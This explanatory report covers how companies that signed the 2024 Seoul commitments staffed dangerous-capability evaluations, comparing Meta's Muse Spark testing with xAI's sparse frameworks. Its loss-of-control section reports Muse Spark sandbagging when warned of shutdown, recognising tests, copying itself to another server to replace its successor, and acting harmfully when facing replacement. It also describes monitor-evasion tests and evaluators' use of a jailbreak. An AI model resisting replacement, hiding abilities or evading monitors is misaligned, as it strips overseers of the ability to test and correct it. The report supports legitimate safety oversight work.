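# Evaluation teams at companies that signed the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

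## What the companies promised in Seoul and what keeping the promise takes

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) are eight voluntary promises that AI companies made about testing and controlling their most advanced models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies had signed by then, and four more had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to check its models for severe risks and to publish a safety framework, a document that states which severe risks it tests for, what results would be intolerable and what it would do if it found them. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

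Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (through Google DeepMind) already had frameworks and staff to carry them out. The other seventeen signatories had not published a framework when the governments announced the commitments. Most of them had to find people for the work or decide that they could manage without them. How many people they needed depends on the wording of the commitments and on how much work a serious test takes.

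### The wording

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the official text, groups the eight promises under three outcomes. The first five promises, under the first outcome, concern risk. Companies promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training (I). They will set thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which a framework requires safeguards or forbids release (II). They will explain how they choose safeguards that keep a model within those limits (III) and what they will do if a model crosses one (IV). In the extreme, they will not develop or deploy the model at all. They will also keep investing in their ability to do all this (V). Promise VI, the only one under the second outcome, concerns accountability inside the company. Under the third outcome, companies promise to be open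 about how they carry out the other promises (VII) and to explain what part outsiders play (VIII).

Promise VI comes closest to a staffing rule. It commits companies to keeping up their internal governance, including by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources", but the signatories agreed on no headcount, budget or share of computing power that would count as sufficient. The EU's later code of practice for general-purpose AI is more concrete. According to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), companies that follow the code must provide the people responsible for risk with staff, money, computing power and access to information. Evaluation capacity consists of similar resources, namely the people, tools, computing power and access that a company needs to design, run and interpret tests and to act on the results.

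Under promise V, companies will "continually invest in advancing their ability" to carry out the first four promises. A long contract with an outside consultant could easily fit this promise, but hiring the consultant for a single test before a launch would be hard to reconcile with it if the company kept none of the consultant's knowledge afterwards.

The two clauses on outsiders are looser. Under promise I, companies should consider results from "internal and external evaluations as appropriate" in their risk assessments, and each company decides when an external evaluation is appropriate. External evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models, such as government institutes, nonprofits or paid specialist firms. Under promise VIII, companies must explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing risk, so a company that involves none can keep the promise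 by saying so.

No clause requires an in-house evaluation team. The strongest hint of one is in the preamble, outside the numbered promises, where the companies affirm that they will follow current best practice, including "internal and external red-teaming", meaning deliberate attacks on their own models to find dangerous behaviour. Someone has to do the internal red-teaming, but it could be an existing security department or, arguably, a contractor, meaning an outside firm or worker paid to do part of the company's own testing under its direction.

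The promises are voluntary, although laws in the European Union and California have since made some similar duties binding. They cover only "frontier AI", meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company with weaker models has a reason to do less. Promise VII, however, covers how companies carry out promise VI, so a company that publishes nothing about the resources behind its testing is arguably falling short, unless it can argue that disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

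### Who signed and who has published

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the first sixteen signatories by region. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Cohere is Canadian and Mistral AI is French. G42, a technology group, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed research centre, are both in Abu Dhabi. The search company Naver and Samsung Electronics are South Korean, and Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, is Chinese. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more names were added on 7 February 2025. The four additions were the Chinese model developers 01.AI and MiniMax, the American coding start-up Magic and the chipmaker Nvidia.

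METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one in September of that year, according to the dates in METR's *Published company policies*. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in the month of the Seoul summit. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four frameworks that met its definition. The fourth was Magic's, published in July.

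Six months later there were twelve frameworks, according to a March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The November update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) dates more than half of at least twelve frameworks to 2025. Together, the two counts imply that about seven companies published in the first three months of that year, around the Paris deadline. That February, the watchdog group The Midas Project checked the documents against the promises. It found that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, had missed at least one component, according to its release in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

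METR's December 2025 edition still covers twelve frameworks. Its index page, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR lists two other companies separately from the twelve: IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names the same six signatories as not having published a framework.

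In 2026 the changes came mainly from companies that already had a framework. In April Meta replaced its original document with what it calls a more rigorous one, described in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic's framework went through several versions. Of the six companies without a published framework, Mistral and Zhipu still had none when Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) closed its evidence on 3 June 2026. Meanwhile, Mistral launched Mistral Large 4, its largest and most capable model, in October. The Index does not cover the other four companies, so METR's count is the latest available for them.

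In the table, exact dates for 2025 versions come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). "By March 2025" marks a framework among METR's twelve for which the sources here give no exact first date.

| Signatory | Framework | First published | Later versions, or status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | v2.2, May 2025; v3.0, February 2026; v3.4, 2026 | METR |
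| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Version 2, 15 April 2025 | Future of Life Institute |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Future of Life Institute |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | July 2024 | | *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | By March 2025 | 1.1, 14 July 2025; replaced by the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, 8 April 2026 | Meta |
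| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft by March 2025 | Final version, 20 August 2025 | Future of Life Institute |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | By March 2025 | | METR |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | By March 2025 | | METR |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | By March 2025 | | METR |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | | METR |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | | METR |
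| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | | METR |
| IBM | Summary of existing governance practices | | No framework for severe risks | METR |
| Samsung | On-device AI Safety Framework | | Different in kind from the twelve | METR |
| Mistral, Zhipu | None | | As of 3 June 2026 | Future of Life Institute |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | None | | As of December 2025 | METR |

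Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores measure what a company has written down, so they don't show how many good evaluators it employs. By METR's reading, Naver, Cohere and Nvidia set no capability thresholds, though promise II allows other kinds of thresholds.

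### One evaluation, step by step

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could substantially help someone cause severe harm, or could escape its developer's control. Help with cyberattacks is a good example because evaluators publish a fair amount about how they test for it.

The work starts with a threat scenario, an account of who might attack what and how the model would help. In one scenario from Meta's first framework, reproduced by Stelling and colleagues, a model automates the end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network whose owners follow best practice, with every patch installed and multi-factor authentication switched on. Writing such a scenario takes people who know how real intrusions unfold and someone with the authority to say which harms the company would refuse to risk. A company can hire help with the drafting. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the scoring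 study, helped write G42's framework. Only Meta and xAI publish concrete scenarios or causal pathways.

Security engineers then turn the scenario into tasks that a model can attempt and a computer can score. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes three sets of these tasks, which Irregular used in an evaluation with OpenAI. The first has 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware, with no planted flaw for the model to find. The second has ten long operations in which the model must plan, adapt and recover from mistakes. The third has 22 short, well-defined tasks. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has experts build "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which the model must carry out a chain of attacks.

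This is probably the easiest step to buy from outside. OpenAI brought in Irregular even though it has its own evaluators. But the tests go out of date. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in two of the three areas that Irregular's short tasks cover, and tasks that a model always solves can't be used to tell whether its successor is more dangerous. Someone has to keep writing harder tasks and build a sealed environment to run them in, because the tasks require a capable model to carry out attacks. In October 2026 AISI described security changes to its own testing, and it has published an incident report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during a cyber evaluation.

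The ordinary release version of a model may refuse to attack anything, and a refusal reveals little about ability. Evaluators therefore want a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals. If the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are secret, only the developer can produce this version. The developer's training engineers have to make it, and its security staff have to guard it. An outside firm can use it if the developer grants access. If the model is open-weight, anyone with the skill can train the refusals away.

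Even a model that attempts a task may fail for reasons such as a badly written prompt or a missing tool. Elicitation is the work of drawing out the model's full ability through better prompts and tools, repeated attempts or further training. Research engineers do this work, and it has no clear stopping point because a poor result may mean either that the model is weak or that nobody tried hard enough. METR found a commitment to full elicitation in seven of the twelve frameworks: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. Outside specialists can do much of this work if they get enough time and access, but the people who trained the model start with an advantage because they usually know how it behaves.

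Evaluators need enough computing power to run each test many times, because a model's behavior varies between attempts. If a model succeeds at a given attack with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and an attacker may need only one success. On Irregular's long operations, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, but it succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios.

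Precise estimates also cost money because they take many runs. For a task that a model solves half the time, ten runs leave a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and reducing it to five takes a hundred. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is good enough. A company can rent the machines and hand the whole operation to a contractor, but it should still have somebody read the transcripts. A broken tool may have caused a failed run, and an apparent success may rely on a trick that would not work on a real target.

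A success rate is more informative alongside a human baseline. Digital Today reported that AISI estimated a human expert might need about 12 hours for one reverse-engineering task, which GPT-5.5 completed in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. AISI also uses human times to define a "time horizon", the length of task, in expert working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon for 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If that pace held, a company that tested every six months would find that the horizon had more than doubled each time.

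A baseline takes many hours of skilled people's time, which is expensive but easy to contract for. So is the work of recruiting and supervising participants in an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a risky task with and without the model. Anthropic used such trials to measure how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices with biological tasks.

Someone then has to compare the results with a threshold, which is difficult because the thresholds don't convert directly into scores. Meta's original threshold was whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. Microsoft uses qualitative descriptions to sort capabilities into low, medium, high and critical. The cyber ranges in AISI's trends report had no active defenders, so a model that completed every one might still be unable to break into the well-protected company in Meta's scenario. Irregular concluded that offensive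 use of GPT-6 Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but also that the model's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. Whether those findings cross a threshold depends on where the threshold is and how one interprets it.

Outsiders can advise on this comparison, and promise II calls for input from "trusted actors" when companies set their thresholds. Developers can also share safety methods and information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute describes an agreement among the members to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. But the company has to make the judgement itself, so it needs at least a few employees who understand the tests well enough to question them.

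The release decision is the only step that a company cannot buy from an outside supplier. At Amazon, the evaluation team must report any crossed threshold to the senior vice president in charge of the model, the chief security officer and the lawyers. Senior leaders then decide whether the safeguards are good enough to go ahead. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates make the final decision. Some public evidence of the decision should appear in the model report, which a company publishes with a model to give the model's test results. Companies also call this report a system card, model card or preparedness report.

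### Four views of what the late adopters built

A company could buy nearly every part of an evaluation, from the threat scenario to the human baseline, but it would still need engineers to prepare the model, someone able to interpret the results and an executive willing to act on them. That might take five people or a hundred, and the disagreement about the late adopters is largely about how many they ended up with and whether the number matters.

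The most favourable view is that some late adopters built real evaluation teams, with Meta as the main example. Sceptics think companies published frameworks with few people to carry them out, and cite xAI above all. Others think a large company such as Amazon or Microsoft does not need a separate team because its existing departments and outside evaluators can share the work. Another argument is that a developer whose models trail the frontier does not need one either, because its models add little danger beyond what stronger models already pose.

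## The case that late adopters built real teams, with Meta as the main example

On the most favourable view, some companies that started late now employ people who can design a dangerous-capability evaluation, run it on a model without trained refusals and delay a release if the results are bad. Meta comes closest to arguing for this view. When it introduced its current framework in April 2026, it promised a series of reports on how it tested its models, where the tests fell short and how it closed the gaps. This section reconstructs the fuller argument from those reports and the framework.

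The main strength of this case is that it relies on evidence of work done. For a model called Muse Spark, Meta describes training a helpful-only model, setting up a sealed computing cluster for weapons-related questions and checking thousands of hacking attempts for cheating. A few lawyers and policy staff could write a framework, but they couldn't do this work. Meta also published unflattering results. It rated the model "high" risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and it reported scores much worse than its rivals'. A company that only wanted to look compliant would have had little reason to do all this.

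But the argument is mostly about Meta, which is far richer than most of the other sixteen late adopters and wants to compete with OpenAI and Google at the frontier. Its example is therefore a poor guide to what Cohere or Naver could afford or would want.

### From the first framework to Muse Spark

Meta published its first framework, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025, the month of the Paris deadline. It released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, in April. Critics accused the company of training a model on test questions, which a former Meta executive denied (Fortune, 2026). The accusation concerned ordinary performance scores, but it can't have helped Meta's credibility as a tester of its own models. Llama 4 came out a year before the first of the new safety reports. The report on Muse Spark includes Llama 4's scores on dangerous knowledge for comparison. On a test of practical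 virology, Llama 4 Maverick scored 26.1% and Muse Spark scored 49.7%.

In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI models, for $14.3 billion, according to *Meta's Post-Llama Era Begins*, a post on a software vendor's blog. Alexandr Wang, who had run Scale AI, became Meta's Chief AI Officer and head of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2026) reported that the unit spent nine months rebuilding Meta's AI from scratch. Meta announced the unit's first product, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 in *Introducing Muse Spark*.

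Unlike Llama, Muse Spark is proprietary, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the Muse family would also include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta assumed that users would never have Muse Spark's weights, so it did not test what an attacker could do by retraining the model. An open release would make those tests necessary.

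Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the renamed second version of the 2025 document, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that power. A model is "high" risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of Meta's threat scenarios. Meta may then release it only with tested safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The top level, "critical", applies if even continued development could contribute to a scenario, or if release would uniquely enable one and no safeguard could prevent it.

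Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* runs to more than 150 pages. It is dated 28 April, twenty days after the model's launch, so the public was using the model before outsiders could read the full evidence. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version in which several copies of the model work together, and gives it the same ratings. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) followed on 9 July, with one important change.

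| Risk area | Muse Spark before safeguards | Muse Spark 1.1 before safeguards | Both after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | High | High | Moderate or lower |
| Cyber | Moderate or lower | High not ruled out | Moderate or lower |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

Meta later released its most capable models in October (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026) and a small one, Muse Ember, in November (Meta, *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model*, 2026). Under the framework, Meta must publish a new report whenever it releases a frontier model that it has trained from scratch, or one whose dangerous capabilities have materially grown.

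### The people Meta names

The MSL (Meta Superintelligence Labs) Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team and the AI Security Team signed both the April and July reports. Both teams are under the Director of Alignment and Risk, who is responsible for assessing risks, writing the reports and updating the framework. The director answers to the Chief AI Officer.

Meta promises that the Chief AI Officer will give the director enough people, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art risk mitigation and assessment". This is close to a commitment in the EU's code of practice, which Meta declined to sign. It is more specific than promise VI of the Seoul commitments because it identifies who must provide the resources and who must receive them, but it contains no number that an outsider could check.

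The framework is less clear about who approves a release. One passage gives the decision to either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, but a later one requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. For Muse Spark, both decided on the risk ratings, and the legal, policy, risk and compliance departments took part in a review that ended in sign-off.

On either reading, the decision lies within the unit that builds the models. The director reports to the Chief AI Officer, whose job is to catch up with Google and OpenAI. Meta also has checks from outside the unit, including a company-wide risk review before every launch and oversight by the board. But in its account of its governance, Meta doesn't explain what would happen if the reviewers wanted to stop a model and the Chief AI Officer wanted to ship it.

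### Chemical and biological tests

Meta first gave Muse Spark general tests of biological skill. The model scored well above the human expert baseline in practical virology, and about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Such scores are hard to interpret because legitimate researchers need the same knowledge. Meta therefore worked with Faculty, an AI company, on 44 tasks closer to a real attack. The tasks cover steps at which an attacker would probably get stuck without help. Of these tasks, 15 are chemical, 16 are biological and 13 are operational, such as planning and avoiding discovery.

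Staff ran these tasks on an isolated cluster, using the helpful-only model. Even this version refused fairly often, because Meta could not remove all the safety data from its training. The evaluators got around the refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. They sampled up to ten answers for each task, and an open-weight model marked them against a scheme written by experts. A task counted as "possibly enabling" if its answers earned at least 50% of the points on average, and as "likely enabling" if they earned at least 70%.

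Muse Spark reached at least the lower mark on 10 of the chemical tasks, 8 of the biological ones and 12 of the operational ones. The strongest open-weight model in the comparison did about as well, with 8, 9 and 12. A separate group of consultants read some of Muse Spark's answers and agreed that it could lower barriers for attackers. Meta could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to an attack, which made it "high" risk.

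Meta reported no uplift trial, although its framework lists uplift studies among the methods it can use. It relied on written answers graded by another model, and the experts disagreed about which mistakes would make an attack fail. These limitations matter little for the "high" rating, because Meta chose the more cautious rating when in doubt, but they would matter much more if Meta used the same kind of evidence to justify a lower one.

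The lower rating after safeguards is easier to question. The finished product, Meta AI, refused 98% of the 501 dangerous requests in BioTIER, a biosecurity test, while GPT-5.4 refused about 75%. Meta AI also held up well when evaluators disguised the requests with well-known tricks, but those tricks were fixed templates, and a real attacker would adapt. Meta also tried a series of attacks on a broader set of forbidden requests, ending with an AI attacker that could change tactics over several turns. Together, the attacks broke through on 52% of the requests to the product's "Thinking" mode, down from 63% before a late fix.

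Meta had not yet run adaptive attacks in the chemical and biological area, though it said it planned to look into them. It also has other safeguards that it keeps confidential, such as monitoring users over time, so the 52% does not estimate how often an attacker would succeed with a weapons question. It does suggest that refusal rates on fixed tests are weak support for "moderate or lower". By July, Muse Spark 1.1 was much harder to break. In a comparison on the broader test, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against it and 25.2% of the time against the original model.

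In April Meta also put off a full assessment of the highest-risk scenario, in which Muse Spark helps well-resourced experts develop new biological weapons. It concentrated on the other scenarios because the model was available only in Meta's own products, without an interface for outside developers. Muse Spark 1.1 had one. Meta reran its tests of biological design tools, which are the most relevant to expert groups, but the "high" rating in July again covered only the scenarios it had assessed in April.

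### Cyber tests

The main public test of hacking ability was Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from past security competitions. Muse Spark had a command line, a programming tool and up to 24 hours for each attempt. It solved 65.4% of the challenges on the first attempt and 82.2% within 30 attempts. Anthropic had reported 93% and 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Some of the 40 challenges were easy for Muse Spark, but it failed all thirty attempts at seven others, and a few more attempts would probably not have changed that. If its chance of success had instead been 65.4% on every challenge, three attempts would have been enough to solve about 96% of them.

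Meta also checked the successes for cheating. A language model reviewed every one, and staff examined those it flagged. On two challenges they found solutions that relied on answers published online, and they counted these as failures.

A low score can also reflect poor elicitation, and the team tested for that. On CyberGym, in which models look for vulnerabilities in real open-source software, Muse Spark succeeded 43.5% of the time, while Anthropic had reported 66.6% for Opus 4.6. When Meta ran Opus 4.6 in its own setup, it got 72.2%, so a weak setup does not explain the gap. This is some of the best evidence in the report for real in-house skill, because the Seoul commitments did not require the extra run, and doing it took people who understood why the first comparison might mislead.

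Irregular, the security firm that tested GPT-6 Astra, supplied 27 short tasks and ten long operations against networks of several machines, and gave Muse Spark twenty runs at each. The model solved 19 of the short tasks at least once and none of the long operations. In some of the operations it broke into a first machine using a well-known technique, but it consistently failed to move on to the next. Meta rated the cyber risk "moderate" largely because the model could not combine its skills.

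That rating lasted about three months. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of Cybench on the first attempt, close enough to the maximum that Meta now uses the test only to decide whether a model needs harder ones. The model still did badly on harder tests, succeeding in 0.5% of its attempts at Irregular's long operations. On ExploitGym, where a model must turn a known vulnerability into a working attack, it solved 5 of 869 tasks in two hours, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 216.

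Even so, Meta decided that it could not rule out "high", partly because outside developers could now connect the model to their own tools. It added safeguards to match. Meta could have used the harder tests as an excuse to keep the lower rating.

### Loss-of-control tests

In its work on keeping AI systems under human control, Meta concentrates on whether a model could defeat testing before release or automated monitoring afterwards.

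A model that sped up AI research could make AI advance faster than companies can test it. Meta measured how close Muse Spark was to doing this with AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent machine learning papers, running each task ten times with different random seeds. Each run could use one high-end chip for 24 hours, for a maximum of 4,800 chip-hours per model tested. That is a small amount of computing for Meta, but engineers still need to look after the runs. On a second test, MLE-bench, Meta got results from four runs per task instead of ten for Muse Spark because of infrastructure problems.

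Muse Spark beat the best published human results on 5 of the 20 AIRS-Bench tasks, though on two of those it did so in fewer than half of its attempts. On MLE-bench, which uses past data science competitions, it earned a medal-level score in 15.8% of attempts. Meta had set 60% as its level for concern. None of the three rival models reached 60% either, although Claude Opus 4.6 reached 52%, possibly because it had memorized winning solutions. Meta gives little reason for choosing 60%, and it treats such levels as reference points that do not determine the rating by themselves.

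A model could also deceive testers by hiding its abilities. When evaluators told Muse Spark to do badly on chemical and biological questions, its score fell by about 32 percentage points. When they instead warned it that too much skill would get it shut down, its score fell by almost 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant on two of six question sets. Meta called this "emerging evidence" of strategic behaviour but found no sign of it in the tests that decided the release.

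In the monitoring test, the evaluators gave the model a main task and a hidden harmful one. The model completed both in 36.2% of runs without a monitor and in 8.8% of runs when another model monitored its actions and answers.

Apollo Research, a nonprofit-turned-company that tests models for deception, reported the most awkward findings. Muse Spark recognised Apollo's scenarios as tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before, and its reasoning sometimes named Apollo. When given a strong goal and the opportunity, it often copied itself to another server and replaced the model meant to succeed it. Apollo warned that good behaviour in its tests might only show that the model had recognised them as tests.

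Meta investigated this and found a statistically significant effect in 3 of its 20 alignment evaluations. In one, the model correctly declined to answer 82% of the time when it voiced suspicion of a test, and 57% of the time otherwise. Other differences between the runs could explain part of that gap. In the chemical and biological tests, the model voiced suspicion in at most 2.1% of cases, so the problem weakens the evidence about how Muse Spark tends to behave more than the evidence about what it can do. However, Meta acknowledges that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

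In another set of scenarios, in which an office assistant faced replacement, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Muse Spark 1.1 took harmful actions 1.1% of the time.

Meta's April report also has some small inconsistencies. The text gives 53% for the biological tasks, but the chart shows 8 of 16, and the report gives two different figures for how often the model produced working code on AIRS-Bench. Neither inconsistency affects a rating, but a final check should have caught them.

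### What the outside firms did

Meta did not do all of this alone. It names at least ten outside organisations, and their roles varied a good deal.

| Organisation | Work on Muse Spark |
|---|---|
| Deloitte, Frontier Design | Advised on chemical and biological threats, test design and interpretation |
| Faculty | Gave the same kind of advice and developed the 44 attack-related tasks and the biological design tests with Meta |
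| SecureBio | Advised as well, and created or co-created several of the biology and refusal tests |
| Irregular | Supplied private hacking tasks and ran them itself |
| Charlemagne Labs | Analysed how scams work and built a test of 852 scam conversations |
| Apollo Research | Tested for deception, sabotage and resistance to oversight |
| Scale AI | Ran a private test of resistance to harmful requests |
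| HandshakeAI | Had people try to break the safeguards by hand |
| Gray Swan | Tested whether hidden instructions could hijack the model |

This table could also be read as evidence against the view that late adopters built real teams, because outsiders provided some of the most important evidence in each risk area. Faculty's tasks supported the "high" rating, Irregular's long operations supported the "moderate" one, and Apollo's scenarios supported the doubts about the model's behaviour. The chemical and biological work seems to have depended most on contractors. Meta had its own specialists in the field, but it says that designing the tests required intensive work with outside consultants.

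The cyber work supports the defenders' case better. Meta reran Irregular's tasks with its own agent and found no significant difference. It also assembled 198 other challenges, some of which it wrote itself. The helpful-only model would have been harder to contract out, and someone had to combine all these firms' results into a rating. Meta seems to have a team that buys a lot of help and knows enough to check at least some of it.

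HandshakeAI's third-party red teaming was narrow. Its testers spent about 149 hours, mainly on sexual, violent and other crimes and on self-harm. They made 58 attempts to break Meta AI's Thinking mode and succeeded nine times. After Meta made fixes, they retried 34 approaches that had worked on earlier versions, and two still worked. This is useful product testing, but it contributes almost nothing to the ratings for catastrophic risk.

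Scale AI cannot count as an independent evaluator, however good its work, because Meta owns almost half of the company and the officer who must approve Meta's releases used to run it. The damage looks limited in this case. Scale AI's test measured refusals, so it did not directly measure how dangerous the model's abilities were. Muse Spark also scored behind the GPT and Claude models in the comparison, and Scale AI published those results on its own website.

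Scale AI researchers also worked with the University of Maryland to develop PropensityBench, another test Meta used, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. The findings from Irregular and Apollo deserve more weight as independent evidence about Muse Spark, though both worked with Meta's cooperation and the results appear in Meta's report.

### How large and how stable the team is

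Meta gives no headcount for the two teams. The work includes training a special version of the model, designing biology tests, running long hacking experiments, studying deception and attacking the product's safeguards. Five people are unlikely to have done all of that and also written the report. A few dozen seems more plausible, but that is a guess based on the amount of work. A small permanent group that borrowed engineers from the rest of the company for a few months could have produced the same document.

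The July report is better evidence of a lasting team than the April one, even though it is less thorough in places. Meta referred readers to the April report for the attack-related chemical and biological tasks instead of reporting new results. But the evaluators introduced harder cyber tests and changed a rating when the model improved. A group that existed only for the launch of Muse Spark would have had trouble doing this within three months.

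Neither report shows how many people joined or left. The contact for questions was Summer Yue in April and Nathaniel Li in July, which could reflect a departure or a different division of work. Hiring and departure figures would show whether Meta is adding to the evaluation capacity it built for Muse Spark or losing it. That could change quickly, given that Meta rebuilt its whole AI organisation in 2025.

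## The case that frameworks were published with few people behind them, with xAI as the main example

Unlike the work in Meta's reports, the work described in the documents that xAI published in 2025 could plausibly have been done by a handful of people, and sceptics think that is roughly what happened. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and makes the Grok models. It now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), though it still uses both names.

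In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute saw "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and called the company's thresholds effectively non-binding, because no procedure tied crossing one to a decision about release. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that the framework does very little to reduce risk and suggests the company "isn't thinking seriously about catastrophic risks". In February 2025, Tyler Johnston's Midas Project had already faulted xAI over its Seoul commitments.

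These critics mostly judged documents. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before xAI issued a new framework and two much longer model cards. xAI was also not among the five companies that answered the Institute's survey, which included questions about safety teams, so it may have more safety staff than the Institute's evidence suggests.

### A draft, a missed date and a late model card

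xAI (2025) published a draft Risk Management Framework on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. Where the limits should have stood, the draft had "X%" and an example in brackets. xAI promised an updated version within three months. A second draft from xAI, dated 20 February, could technically count as that update, but it still had placeholders and left the choice of limits on dangerous knowledge to a future version. The final xAI *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days after the three months ran out.

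xAI also expected the draft to apply only to "future models not currently in development". In a later data disclosure, attached to its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the company says it began training both Grok 3 and Grok 4 around September 2024. Read literally, the draft covered neither model. The first model on xAI's list that began training after February 2025 is Grok 4.1, which started around May.

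xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Eight days later Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that the company had published no system card for it. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the same date as the final framework, six weeks after the launch. It was the company's first model card, according to AI Lab Watch.

The delay matters because the card describes the product as it stood in August. xAI credits much of Grok 4's good behaviour to its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. With that prompt in place, Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's test. But according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI apparently added the instructions against misuse only in late August. If so, the published refusal rates are little evidence of how well Grok 4 was protected against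 misuse in its first six weeks.

### What the final framework left out

The February draft listed six public tests of dangerous knowledge or skill, each with an example limit. Under its rule, safeguards were adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within the limits. The August framework has neither those six limits nor the rule.

| Test | Example limit in the draft | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | Human experts |
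|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (practical virology) | 15% | 60% | 61% | 22% |
| WMDP, biology (hazardous knowledge) | 65% | 87% | 87% | 61% |
| ProtocolQA (faulty lab protocols) | 50% | 76% | 79% | 79% |
| BioLP-bench (faulty lab protocols) | 20% | 47% | 37% | 38% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 43% | 39% | |
| WMDP, cyber (hazardous knowledge) | 50% | 79% | 84% | |

Both models exceeded every example limit, but this was not a breach because xAI never adopted those limits. xAI also ran these tests with its safeguards off, while the draft's limits seem to have been meant for a model with safeguards on. If xAI had adopted the limits, it would have had to show that safeguards brought all six scores within the limits for each new model, which is much more work than reporting the scores.

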